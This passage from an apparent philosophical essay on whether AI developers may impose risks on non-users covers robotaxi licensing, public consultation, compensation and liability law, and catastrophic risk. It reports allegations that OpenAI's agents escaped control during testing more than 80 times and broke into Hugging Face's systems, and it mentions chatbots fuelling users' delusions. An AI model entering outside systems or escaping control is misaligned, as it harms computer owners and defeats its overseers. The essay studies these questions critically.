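California's public licensing provides a much better test of Steel's argument. On 10 August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The companies could already give free rides on those terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The vote therefore allowed a business to grow when driverless cars were already on the streets.

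San Francisco had opposed the full use of driverless robocabs before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved it. Greenberg Traurig's *CPUC Approves Full Use of Driverless Robocabs in San Francisco* mentions a formal protest from local transport agencies, as well as many comments in support. Melendez and Johns (2023), in *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7*, describe hours of public comment before the vote. Afterwards, the city asked the commission to put its decision on hold.

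The city's main complaint was about information. It argued that the commission had evidence of more than 50 incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews, some by driving over fire hoses. Yet the commission hadn't required Waymo to prevent such incidents, or even to track and report them. The city also argued that the commission had applied its minimum requirements without asking whether they were still enough.

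On Steel's view, the companies had the community's permission because a legitimate state had licensed them. San Franciscans vote in state elections, although only about one Californian in fifty lives in the city. Letting the state decide also makes sense because cars cross city boundaries and hundreds of local bans would make travel difficult. But the city's fire crews were seeing problems that a state commission might miss. The state could reasonably have licensed the cars and still required the companies to report every blocked fire engine.

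California has since moved in that direction. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules in April. Police can now cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also order the cars out of an emergency zone, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

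Another law will fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. According to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, it takes effect on 1 July 2028, almost five years after the vote that San Francisco opposed. A government can fix problems in its licensing system, but residents bear the risk in the meantime.

Permission to operate has spread faster. *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in August the commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, more than tripling its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco. The company said it would expand gradually. Cities now have more power over what the cars do in an emergency, but they still want more say over how the cars operate. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles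 continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials were again asking for more control in November, after a ban on Waymo on California freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

### What a majority may impose

Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011) points out that when "the people" choose a policy, some of them chose a different one. Voters also rarely get to decide on a single policy. *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* concludes that democracies can't be a means of consent at all. Steel could accept much of this and still say that a legitimate government has the authority to set rules for people who voted against it. But a person who loses a vote hasn't given up her complaint the way a volunteer does when she signs a consent form.

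A vote also doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. Suppose a city of a million people votes on letting driverless taxis travel faster. The change benefits 990,000 people by 1 unit each, because they save a little time. It harms the 10,000 people who use white canes by 200 units each, because the cars are more likely to hit them. If everyone votes in their own interest, the proposal wins with 99% of the vote. The total gain is 990,000 units and the total loss is 2 million, so the majority has imposed a policy that fails even a simple cost-benefit test.

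Steel's exception for abused groups probably wouldn't help the cane users. They can vote and organise like everyone else, and they have lost without being persecuted. He keeps the exception narrow to protect the authority of ordinary government, but a policy can be seriously unfair without being abusive enough to qualify.

A majority vote can't be the only test, because it doesn't make an unfair policy fair. Somebody has to choose between policies that are each fair to cane users, such as slower driverless taxis or better protected crossings, and a vote gives each resident an equal part in that choice. But officials should also be able to show cane users that someone measured their particular risk and looked for a safer alternative, and that the policy's benefits to them justify the remaining risk.

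### People who have no vote where the developer is regulated

Chung and Schiff (2025) point out in *AI and the Social Contract* that AI has global reach, while most authorities govern a limited territory. A cane user who is outvoted in San Francisco still had a vote, but a Swede had none on the American rules for Grok, even though its users could edit her photograph. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so even a perfectly democratic American decision would represent a small part of the people American AI systems might affect.

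Foreigners' own governments can sometimes decide for them. If Sweden regulated a chatbot that a company offers there, then on Steel's account the company would have the Swedish community's permission as long as it followed Swedish law. This works much less well for risks that reach a country without anyone offering a product there. Banning an AI agent from the Swedish market won't stop one running in another country from attacking a Swedish computer. A summer visitor who dislikes the mice on Nantucket can avoid them by staying away, but to avoid such an attack the computer's owner might have to disconnect it from the internet.

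If a government wants a foreign developer's system to identify members of a minority it is persecuting, its approval can't count as the minority's approval. Steel's comparison with the unconscious patient is a more plausible basis for offering the same people flood warnings, which almost anyone would want, but it doesn't justify experiments they would probably disagree about.

American regulators might also undercount harm abroad. Suppose that a safeguard would cost American users $10 million and prevent harm worth $2 million in the United States and $30 million elsewhere. A regulator that counts only harm to Americans would reject the safeguard, although the harm it prevents is worth more than three times its cost. The developer can't then tell people abroad that the American government found the risk to them acceptable, because the government never weighed their interests. The developer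 has to justify the risk to them directly, counting their injuries as it would count injuries at home.

### Opinion polls and a "significant say"

Consulting the public can help a developer or regulator find out what people would accept. In 2024, Taiwan's government recruited 447 people by text-message lottery to discuss how online platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams. Stanger describes the group as demographically representative. Many participants initially wanted platforms to disclose how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government included disclosure requirements for deepfakes in a new law.

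If the 447 people were like a random sample, chance would usually move that nine-in-ten result by only about three points either way. The result is therefore fairly good evidence of what Taiwanese people would think after a similar discussion. It is weaker evidence of what they thought beforehand, as the fall in support for disclosing algorithms shows.

An exercise open to everyone has a different weakness, because the participants select themselves. Nearly 8,000 people in Warren County, Kentucky, took part in a month-long online project about the county's future, but they were only about 5% of the population. People with strong opinions or more free time may have been more likely to respond.

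Even a perfect poll wouldn't be consent. Someone who tells a pollster that she supports driverless cars is describing her attitude, not giving a company permission to endanger her, let alone her neighbour. She may know little about the risks and might answer differently if the question were reworded. A poll can still refute a claim of tacit agreement. If most people in a representative sample want slower releases, a developer can't plausibly treat public silence as support for its current pace.

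OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that everyone affected by AI "should have a significant say in how AI develops further", and that iterative deployment has helped bring people into this discussion because they can try the tools themselves. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, similarly wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes rather than by laboratories alone.

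Using ChatGPT probably helps people form an opinion of it, but third parties may first encounter a system when it harms them, after the developer has already decided to release it. American emergency researchers have to consult people while the review board can still change or reject the study. For OpenAI's promise to mean as much, the company would have to tell the groups most at risk what it planned to release, publish their objections, and let someone else decide whether it had answered them.

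## What is owed to people who are harmed?

A developer can consult everyone at special risk and still injure some of them. Compensation can play two roles. It can be a condition of exposing people to the risk, so that a company that couldn't pay for the injuries shouldn't expose them to it. It can also be a debt that arises once somebody is hurt, even if the company was right to take the risk. A driver, for example, meets a condition by buying the required insurance before she drives, and incurs a debt if she then knocks down a cyclist.

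Compensating people who are harmed doesn't prove that the risk was acceptable. If the housemate's revolver had gone off and wounded the sleeping woman, paying the hospital bill wouldn't have made it permissible to pull the trigger.

### Paying instead of asking

Since it is often impossible to ask the eventual victims for consent first, Nozick considered allowing people to impose some risks on others on the condition that they compensate anyone they harm. His standard was full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

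Robert Nozick didn't think compensating people afterwards could justify every harm done without their consent. If people could break a stranger's arm whenever they paid for it afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and nobody would compensate those who were frightened but never attacked. Full compensation also leaves the whole gain with the person who imposes the risk. If that person had needed permission, the person harmed could have bargained for a share.

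*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's objection that payment could become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". Such a fee suits the powerful best, because a company with billions in the bank could pay compensation that would ruin a small firm, and would in effect have bought permission it should have asked for.

This objection is decisive when a company can ask the person affected. xAI couldn't justify undressing a woman in a photograph by paying her. The objection is weaker for the pedestrian, whom no company can practically ask and who is better off with a promise of payment than without one. But the company could still use the promise as an excuse to ignore the city, which it can consult.

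### Jeb's arm

The author of that article, Richard Endörfer, asks what contractualists owe Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, after falling debris costs him an arm. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million risk of such an injury. About ten of them will be hurt. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the loss. One policy pays $500,000 to each victim. Another gives all ten million people 50 cents in advance and pays the victims nothing more. Either policy costs about $5 million, and either is worth the same to each person beforehand:

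0.000001 × $500,000 = $0.50.

An ex ante contractualist looks only at people's prospects before the accident, so she can't explain why Jeb should get the first policy. If the advance payment went up to a dollar, he would have reason to prefer the advance payment. After the accident, the airlines could tell him that he had already received his dollar. Endörfer calls this callous, and argues that the ex ante view therefore fails to show that victims of permissible risks are owed proper compensation.

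One response is that people would prefer the promise of $500,000 because they fear being left with nothing or simply dislike risk. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger advance payment would win them over. He also considers the reply that satisfying cautious people might cost far more than paying the victims. At $10,000 per person, a figure he uses, the total would be $100 billion. He says that no single contributor would have to bear much of the extra cost, but even 100 million passengers would have to pay $1,000 each instead of 5 cents, which they could reasonably refuse. The reply is weak, though, because hardly anyone would demand $10,000 to give up cover against a one-in-a-million risk. A dollar or two would probably be enough, so the objection still stands.

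A better reply is that Jeb now needs help that others can give with little sacrifice. His injury has happened, so nobody has to discount it for being unlikely, and he can reject a principle that lets people ignore it. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty to help stops at an ambulance and a hospital bed, Jeb is still much worse off than he could be. If it extends to the full $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on the same duty to permit flying, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, which was that the ex post view forbade too much.

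The second half of the dilemma seems less damaging than Endörfer suggests. It makes the rival theory more attractive, but Jeb still receives compensation. The reply can't easily explain who should pay him. A duty to help injured people falls on anyone who can easily do so, whereas Jeb seems to have a claim on the airlines and their passengers in particular, since they endangered him for their own benefit.

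The ex post view handles this more directly. Jeb can reject a policy under which he loses an arm and gets nothing, but not one under which he gets close to full compensation. In that case, the people with the most to lose are those who would have to give up flying, so flying is permissible, provided Jeb receives the compensation he is owed.

Endörfer argues that compensation doesn't make every risk permissible. Someone who fires a revolver at strangers' legs, with five of its six chambers loaded, acts wrongly even if he compensates them in full. Compensation may also cost so much that the people who have to pay would rather do without the activity. And nothing compensates a person for her own death. If a death is practically certain and a ban would impose no comparable burden on anyone, Endörfer would forbid the activity. He accepts that this is demanding and might mean keeping flight paths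 away from houses. On this view, a driverless taxi service that prevents more deaths than it causes could be acceptable, but a chatbot feature would not be if it only saved its users time and was practically certain to get somebody killed.

### One injury under two legal rules

Courts use two main rules to decide whether an injured person gets paid. Suppose that a delivery robot runs into a woman on a pavement and breaks her hip, which costs her $200,000 in treatment and lost wages. (The figures are invented.)

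Under negligence, she has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Suppose a second sensor would have cut the chance of such an accident over the robot's working life from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, preventing an average of $200 of harm per robot. If the sensor cost $100, the company was probably careless to leave it out. If it cost $300, the company may have acted reasonably, in which case the woman bears the whole $200,000 loss.

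The company can't defend itself just by pointing out that its rivals leave out the sensor too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice but still counted as a failure of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry some legal weight, since a court can use them to judge what was reasonable.

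Under strict liability, the woman doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. In the purest version, she only has to prove that the robot injured her. Under product liability, she usually also has to prove that the robot was defective. The company might still decide that a $300 sensor isn't worth buying, but it would then have to pay for the broken hips that result.

Strict liability suits iterative deployment better than negligence does. A developer who releases a system to discover unforeseen failures can often argue that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented the first one. Under negligence, the first victim then bears the loss, even though everyone else benefits from what the developer learns.

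### The new European rules

The European Union is about to extend strict liability to AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a new directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still covers older products. The date matters less for systems that developers keep changing, because a substantial software update can count as a new product.

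The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's own device or over the internet, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, or mere information, such as the content of an e-book. Lawyers may well argue about whether a chatbot's harmful advice counts as mere information.

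Any natural person who suffers covered damage may claim compensation, so a pedestrian has the same right as a passenger. Terms of service can't remove that right. The developer owes the same amount even if another person's act also contributed to the damage, which could matter a great deal to someone attacked by a chatbot's user. She would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect helped cause the attack.

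The list of covered damage leaves out many kinds of harm that AI causes. Each loss in the table is assumed to result from a defect in an AI system.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian's broken hip | Yes |
| Medically certified psychological injury from a faked picture | Yes |
| Damage to reputation from the same picture | No |
| Exposure of someone's private messages | No |
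| A job lost because a program discriminated | No |
| Family photographs that an AI agent destroyed | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
| Damage to a company's own servers | No |

People whose losses are not on the list may have claims under other laws, such as data protection or defamation law. But this directive does not help the woman whose reputation was ruined by a fake picture unless she is also ill. The EU had been considering a separate directive on AI liability, which defined a duty of care to include protecting fundamental rights. It abandoned that proposal in early 2025, according to Kierans and colleagues.

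The directive makes claims easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the developer doesn't. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The developer may rebut the presumption.

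A developer has a defence against liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This is hard to prove, and the defence doesn't cover a flaw that a decent test would have found. But it is most likely to succeed against early victims, whose injuries are the first sign of a flaw. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it, and they would have good reason to do so for systems that developers release in order to find their faults.

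### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit alleges public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

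In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also argues that people who rely on connected computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The state is making a third party's objection in legal form, and that objection covers the cost of precautions as well as attacks.

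OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The first point may persuade people that its rivals should be sued too, but it doesn't weaken the complaint of an owner whose computer OpenAI's agents entered. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

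Even if California wins its lawsuit against OpenAI outright, the result might do little for the victims, because civil penalties don't repay anyone whose machines the company damaged. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to change the company's practices and take away any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) adds that the state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $200,000, though the court might count many more.

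### Suits by people who weren't the users

Third parties have also sued OpenAI on their own behalf. A federal judge ruled on 13 April 2026 that the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg could sue in federal court while the estate of Suzanne Adams, the mother he killed, pursued its own case in a state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that the two cases raise different questions, because a chatbot might have contributed to Soelberg's suicide but not to Adams's death, or the other way round. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI has to pay.

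Another case closely resembles that of the imagined woman whose former husband was tracking her down. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces the claims of a woman suing as Jane Doe. She alleges that OpenAI's safety system shut down her former boyfriend's account, that an employee restored it the next day, and that the company did nothing after she reported him for stalking her. If these allegations are true, OpenAI can't say it didn't know who was in danger.

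The largest group of claims concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the killer's first account the previous June without telling the police. Families of seven victims sued in April, and people who were present filed 30 complaints in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The province and a school district are also suing.

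On 3 December, a federal judge ordered the public release of most of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had argued that releasing them might affect a Canadian police investigation, but Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. Again, the judge didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable.

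What a developer owes people who are harmed may depend largely on whether it has a duty to warn. In California, a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone may have to take steps to protect that person. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that courts shouldn't hold it to that standard. OpenAI could hardly report all of the roughly 560,000 users a week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and nearly all of them are harmless, so it has a good reason not to report people for their symptoms alone. But that is a much weaker reason for doing nothing when employees have read a particular user's threats, or when the person he is threatening has written to the company.

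OpenAI has a broader defence in Florida, where it faces suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the court agrees, the claimants will probably have to prove carelessness, whereas the European directive counts software as a product. On 25 November, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss the amended claims too.

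### Losses that payment doesn't reach

Even generous liability rules fail when nobody can tell which injuries a system caused. Suppose, again with invented figures, that chatbots raise the number of deluded people who attack their relatives from 100 a year to 140. Chatbots are responsible for 40 of the 140 attacks, or 29%. A civil claimant usually has to show that her version is more likely than not to be true. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, each family can show only a 29% chance that a chatbot caused the attack, so all 140 lose and developers pay nothing for the 40 attacks they helped to cause.

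If the number rose to 210, the share would be 52% and every family could win, including the 100 whose relatives would have been attacked anyway. A court could instead make developers pay 29% of each of the 140 losses. The total would be right, but a family whose loss was caused by a chatbot would get less than a third of what it lost. Chat records may help distinguish these cases, for example by showing that one attacker's delusions grew with the chatbot's encouragement and that another had planned everything before he first used it. Access to the records therefore matters a great deal to the families, even before any ruling on liability.

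Other victims never find out that they may have a claim. A job applicant may be rejected without learning that a program scored her, or that a fault in it lowered her score. European disclosure rules help only someone who already knows enough to make a plausible claim. For covered damage, she has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. But the right generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, even if she has learned nothing by then. The employer knows that it used the program, so it can tell her much more easily than she can find out on her own.

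A claimant can also win against a company that cannot pay the full damages. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in injuries. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company can pay at most $5 million, so its expected cost is only $50,000. The victims would bear most of the loss. The company also has too little reason to be careful, because it would pay for only a twentieth of the harm.

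After a death, a court can and should order a company to pay for the funeral and replace the wages the family relied on. But Nozick's standard requires compensation to leave the victim no worse off, and no payment to Suzanne Adams's estate could do that for her. So a developer can't justify exposing someone to a risk of death by promising to compensate her if she dies.

A living victim sometimes needs something else more than money. A woman shown in an image generated by Grok may care most about getting it taken down, and a wrongly rejected applicant may care most about having a person read her application again. A developer or operator that can provide these remedies owes them to the victim in addition to any payment.

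### Insurance and a common fund

Compulsory insurance would help when a start-up has no money to compensate the people it harms. If the start-up had to buy $100 million of cover before release, victims could collect from the insurer, and the start-up would pay for the risk through its premiums. An insurer can also refuse cover or charge more when safeguards are poor. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet the legal minimum.

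To set a sensible premium, though, an insurer needs a reliable estimate of how often harm occurs, which exists for Waymo's cars but not for chatbots. Without one, it may charge so much that only the richest developers can afford cover, or set a low limit on payouts. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiological damage at the most insurance it can get. That helps victims get money quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the damage can exceed the cap.

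Insurance pays only when somebody has a valid claim, but a common fund could compensate injured people without requiring them to prove carelessness or identify the right company. Developers would pay into it according to how widely people used their systems and how much harm those systems had caused. Some European countries already have schemes that compensate people harmed by medicines that weren't defective. The new directive lets countries use such schemes when the liable company is insolvent or no one can be held liable, preferably without public money.

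A fund would still have to decide what to do about the 140 attacks. Paying every family in full would cost three and a half times as much as compensating only for the chatbots' share of the harm. That may be better than turning away the 40 families with a just claim. But a woman attacked by a deluded son who had never used a chatbot would get nothing for the same injuries, and she could reasonably ask why. Public health care and disability benefits avoid that unfairness because they depend on what a person needs, whatever injured her. However, taxpayers, including people who never use AI, then pay for the developers' risks.

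If developers made flat contributions to a compensation fund, careful developers would subsidise careless ones, and a company could save money on safeguards while others shared the bill. The fund should therefore pay the victim first and then recover the money from any developer whose fault it can prove. With its own investigators, it would have a better chance of proving fault than an injured person would. Because it would handle claims against many companies, it might also notice a pattern, such as repeated injuries to people who use white canes, before any one developer did.

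## What changes if the damage may be irreversible?

A compensation fund works only if most people, and the courts and companies they rely on, come through an accident intact. The argument for iterative deployment has the same weakness, because it assumes that harm will stay limited enough for society to correct the system afterwards. If a release could do irreversible damage, a developer can't defend it by promising to learn from mistakes.

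### Bounded for whom?

Harm that is small for society can be irreversible for the person who suffers it. If a chatbot helps drive a man to kill his mother, investigators can read the conversations and the developer can retrain the model, but neither will bring her back. X can delete a faked sexual picture of a schoolgirl from its site but not the copies on other people's phones, and one of them may resurface when she is thirty.

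A developer who calls a harm bounded may be right that society can absorb it, but that doesn't justify the harm to the victim. Whether anyone can undo it matters more to her. An agency that wrongly flags a housing benefit claim can restore the payments and apologise, though it can't give back the weeks of worry. Developers therefore have a better case for learning from mistakes they can reverse than from equally common ones they can't, even if society could absorb both.

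Some releases are themselves irreversible. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. A later correction reaches only the people who choose to install it.

Other damage could be impossible for society as a whole to repair, such as that from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can no longer stop. The worst case is human extinction. In the staged release described earlier, a few early victims revealed a flaw in time to protect 9.7 million other people. If the first failure kills everybody, nobody is left to benefit from a correction. Developers could still learn from near misses, but only if smaller failures of the same kind come first and somebody recognises them.

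A clean record offers little reassurance about irreversible harm. If developers release 100 systems without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk, they can be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 3% per release. A 3% risk of extinction would be alarmingly high, and even that bound may not apply to the next system, which will be more capable than the earlier ones.

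### What expected value leaves out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so someone who minimises expected deaths would choose the second. A cautious person might choose the first because she wants above all to avoid a disaster. That preference seems reasonable, but a rule of minimising expected deaths does not allow it.

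Hansson explains that it makes sense to go by expected value when a decision covers so many events that luck largely evens out. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Crashes are common enough that a seat belt law will save about 100 people a year. With a single decision about a rare event, luck doesn't even out, and the option with fewer expected deaths may kill more people. A regulator can reduce this problem by applying one rule to many decisions, but no number of other decisions could even out a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe on that scale.

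The table compares two ways of exposing eight billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death.

| | Separate accidents | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anybody dies | Practically certain | 1 in a million |
| Number of deaths | About 8,000 | Either none or 8 billion |

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) uses the same figure of 8,000 expected deaths to argue that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is a lot to accept for one product. He doesn't rely on that number alone, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He thinks that preventing all future generations from existing would also be a serious loss, but he considers this point unnecessary to the argument when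 everyone now alive is at risk.

### A small chance of catastrophe under each account

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump it. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can say no. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström complained that Sam Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

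If each individual must consent, Altman would have needed everyone affected to agree. Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. He asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be a form of public permission and would share its limits, and no electorate covers the whole world. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty under international law to regulate this danger, but that existing rules deal piecemeal with narrower problems, such as privacy and discrimination.

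In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker thinks that objections based on imposing risk would also rule out ordinary activities. He points out that driving to work endangers other people, and that someone who plays outside might catch a disease that wipes out humanity. Häggström agrees that crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and wouldn't object to an AI system with a risk that small. So they disagree about how much risk is too much.

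The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction she would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them is

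0.98^35 ≈ 0.49,

so humanity would more likely than not be extinct. A limit has to cover the total risk from every version and every developer, which no single company controls.

Hypothetical consent depends on how people in the imagined agreement treat probabilities. Harsanyi's chooser would weigh the chance of disaster against the benefits and might accept a fairly large risk if the benefits were large enough. Rawls's chooser, who compares only the worst positions, would refuse if extinction is worse than anything that could happen without the release. But some people will also die young without advanced AI, and if she considers only her own death, the worst positions with and without the release look much the same.

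Ex ante contractualists have trouble explaining why the catastrophe in the table above is worse. Each person faces a one-in-a-million risk in both columns, so her complaint about her own prospects is equally weak in both. Contractualists can explain the difference only by counting other things she has reason to care about, such as whether her children survive her and whether anyone is left to rebuild.

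Even people who agree on a rule may not agree on the probability. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), includes one who thinks the biggest risk is that people rule out catastrophe as impossible, and another who replies that current methods do not "lead to general AI at all". (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

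Experts can also be wrong in ways their figures don't reflect. Suppose they calculate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that their reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times their figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists looked into whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The test went ahead, and Häggström notes that their written report, which came later, found ignition very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable".

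Hansson gives an example of why the stakes should affect how sure people need to be. He checks a revolver, finds it empty and is willing to say he knows it isn't loaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. He has learned nothing new about the revolver, but a mistake would now kill him.

The fair-distribution account allows early risks partly because the people exposed to them share in later benefits, but an extinction would leave no later benefits to share. A release might still be to each person's advantage when judged beforehand, if the possible gains were large enough, but the developer couldn't make things fair after an extinction.

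If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim compensation or pay it. A smaller catastrophe would leave survivors, but nobody could meet their claims. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore do little to make a developer careful, just as it would for the start-up that could pay only a twentieth of the damage it caused. For these risks, society has to rely on what developers do before release.

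### Risks that even volunteers can't accept

Even if everyone on Earth agreed to a large risk, that might not make it permissible. Segal and Wendler (2024), two bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, think consent has limits. In *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, they imagine a study that enrols ten competent adults and gives each a 50% chance of dying. The study has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the deaths. Segal and Wendler still think the study would be wrong, even if all ten volunteers understood the risk and agreed to it.

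Segal and Wendler think the volunteers' consent can't make such a study permissible, just as a person's consent can't make it permissible to enslave them. They reject the explanation many people would give, that the study would be wrong because it would damage public trust in research. If that were the reason, they argue, the study would be acceptable if the researchers kept it secret or ran it while a war distracted everyone.

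They offer two explanations. Under the Interest Principle, consent can't permit something if people are better off without the power to permit it. People sometimes make terrible decisions, and being able to authorise others to play Russian roulette on them would hardly ever do them any good. Under the Respect Principle, consent can't permit something if treating a person as able to agree to it would be disrespectful. Respecting people includes taking seriously their interest in staying alive.

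Neither principle rules out all serious risks. Researchers studying kidney disease sometimes need to take tissue from volunteers, a procedure that kills between about 1 in 8,000 and 3 in 1,000 of the people who have it done. Segal and Wendler think consent can permit this because the risk is comparable to that of donating a kidney, and because people have a strong interest in being able to make sacrifices for others. They leave the exact limit to informed judgement. Other bioethicists, including Steel, deny that there is any absolute limit for consenting adults.

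Segal and Wendler's argument is convincing for the imagined study, but it applies less directly to AI. It concerns net risks, meaning risks that exceed what the participant herself might gain. A dying patient, however, may accept a very dangerous operation because it could save her. The argument therefore counts most strongly against releases that mainly benefit other people. It also matters for children, who can't consent, because research guidelines generally limit their net risks to minimal or slightly more, and any risk of extinction would fall on all of them.

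### The case for going ahead

Refusing to release a system can also harm people. If a city keeps out driverless taxis as safe as Waymo's, human drivers will keep injuring pedestrians whom the taxis would have avoided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned that AI could end humanity, has extended this argument to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because the world without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases, reverse ageing and help prevent wars and pandemics.

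His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching increases average life expectancy if

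(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

He lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret military projects or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so developers could build much more powerful systems as soon as it ended. People would then face those systems without having learned from weaker ones. A pause that came too early might also look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when a pause would do more good.

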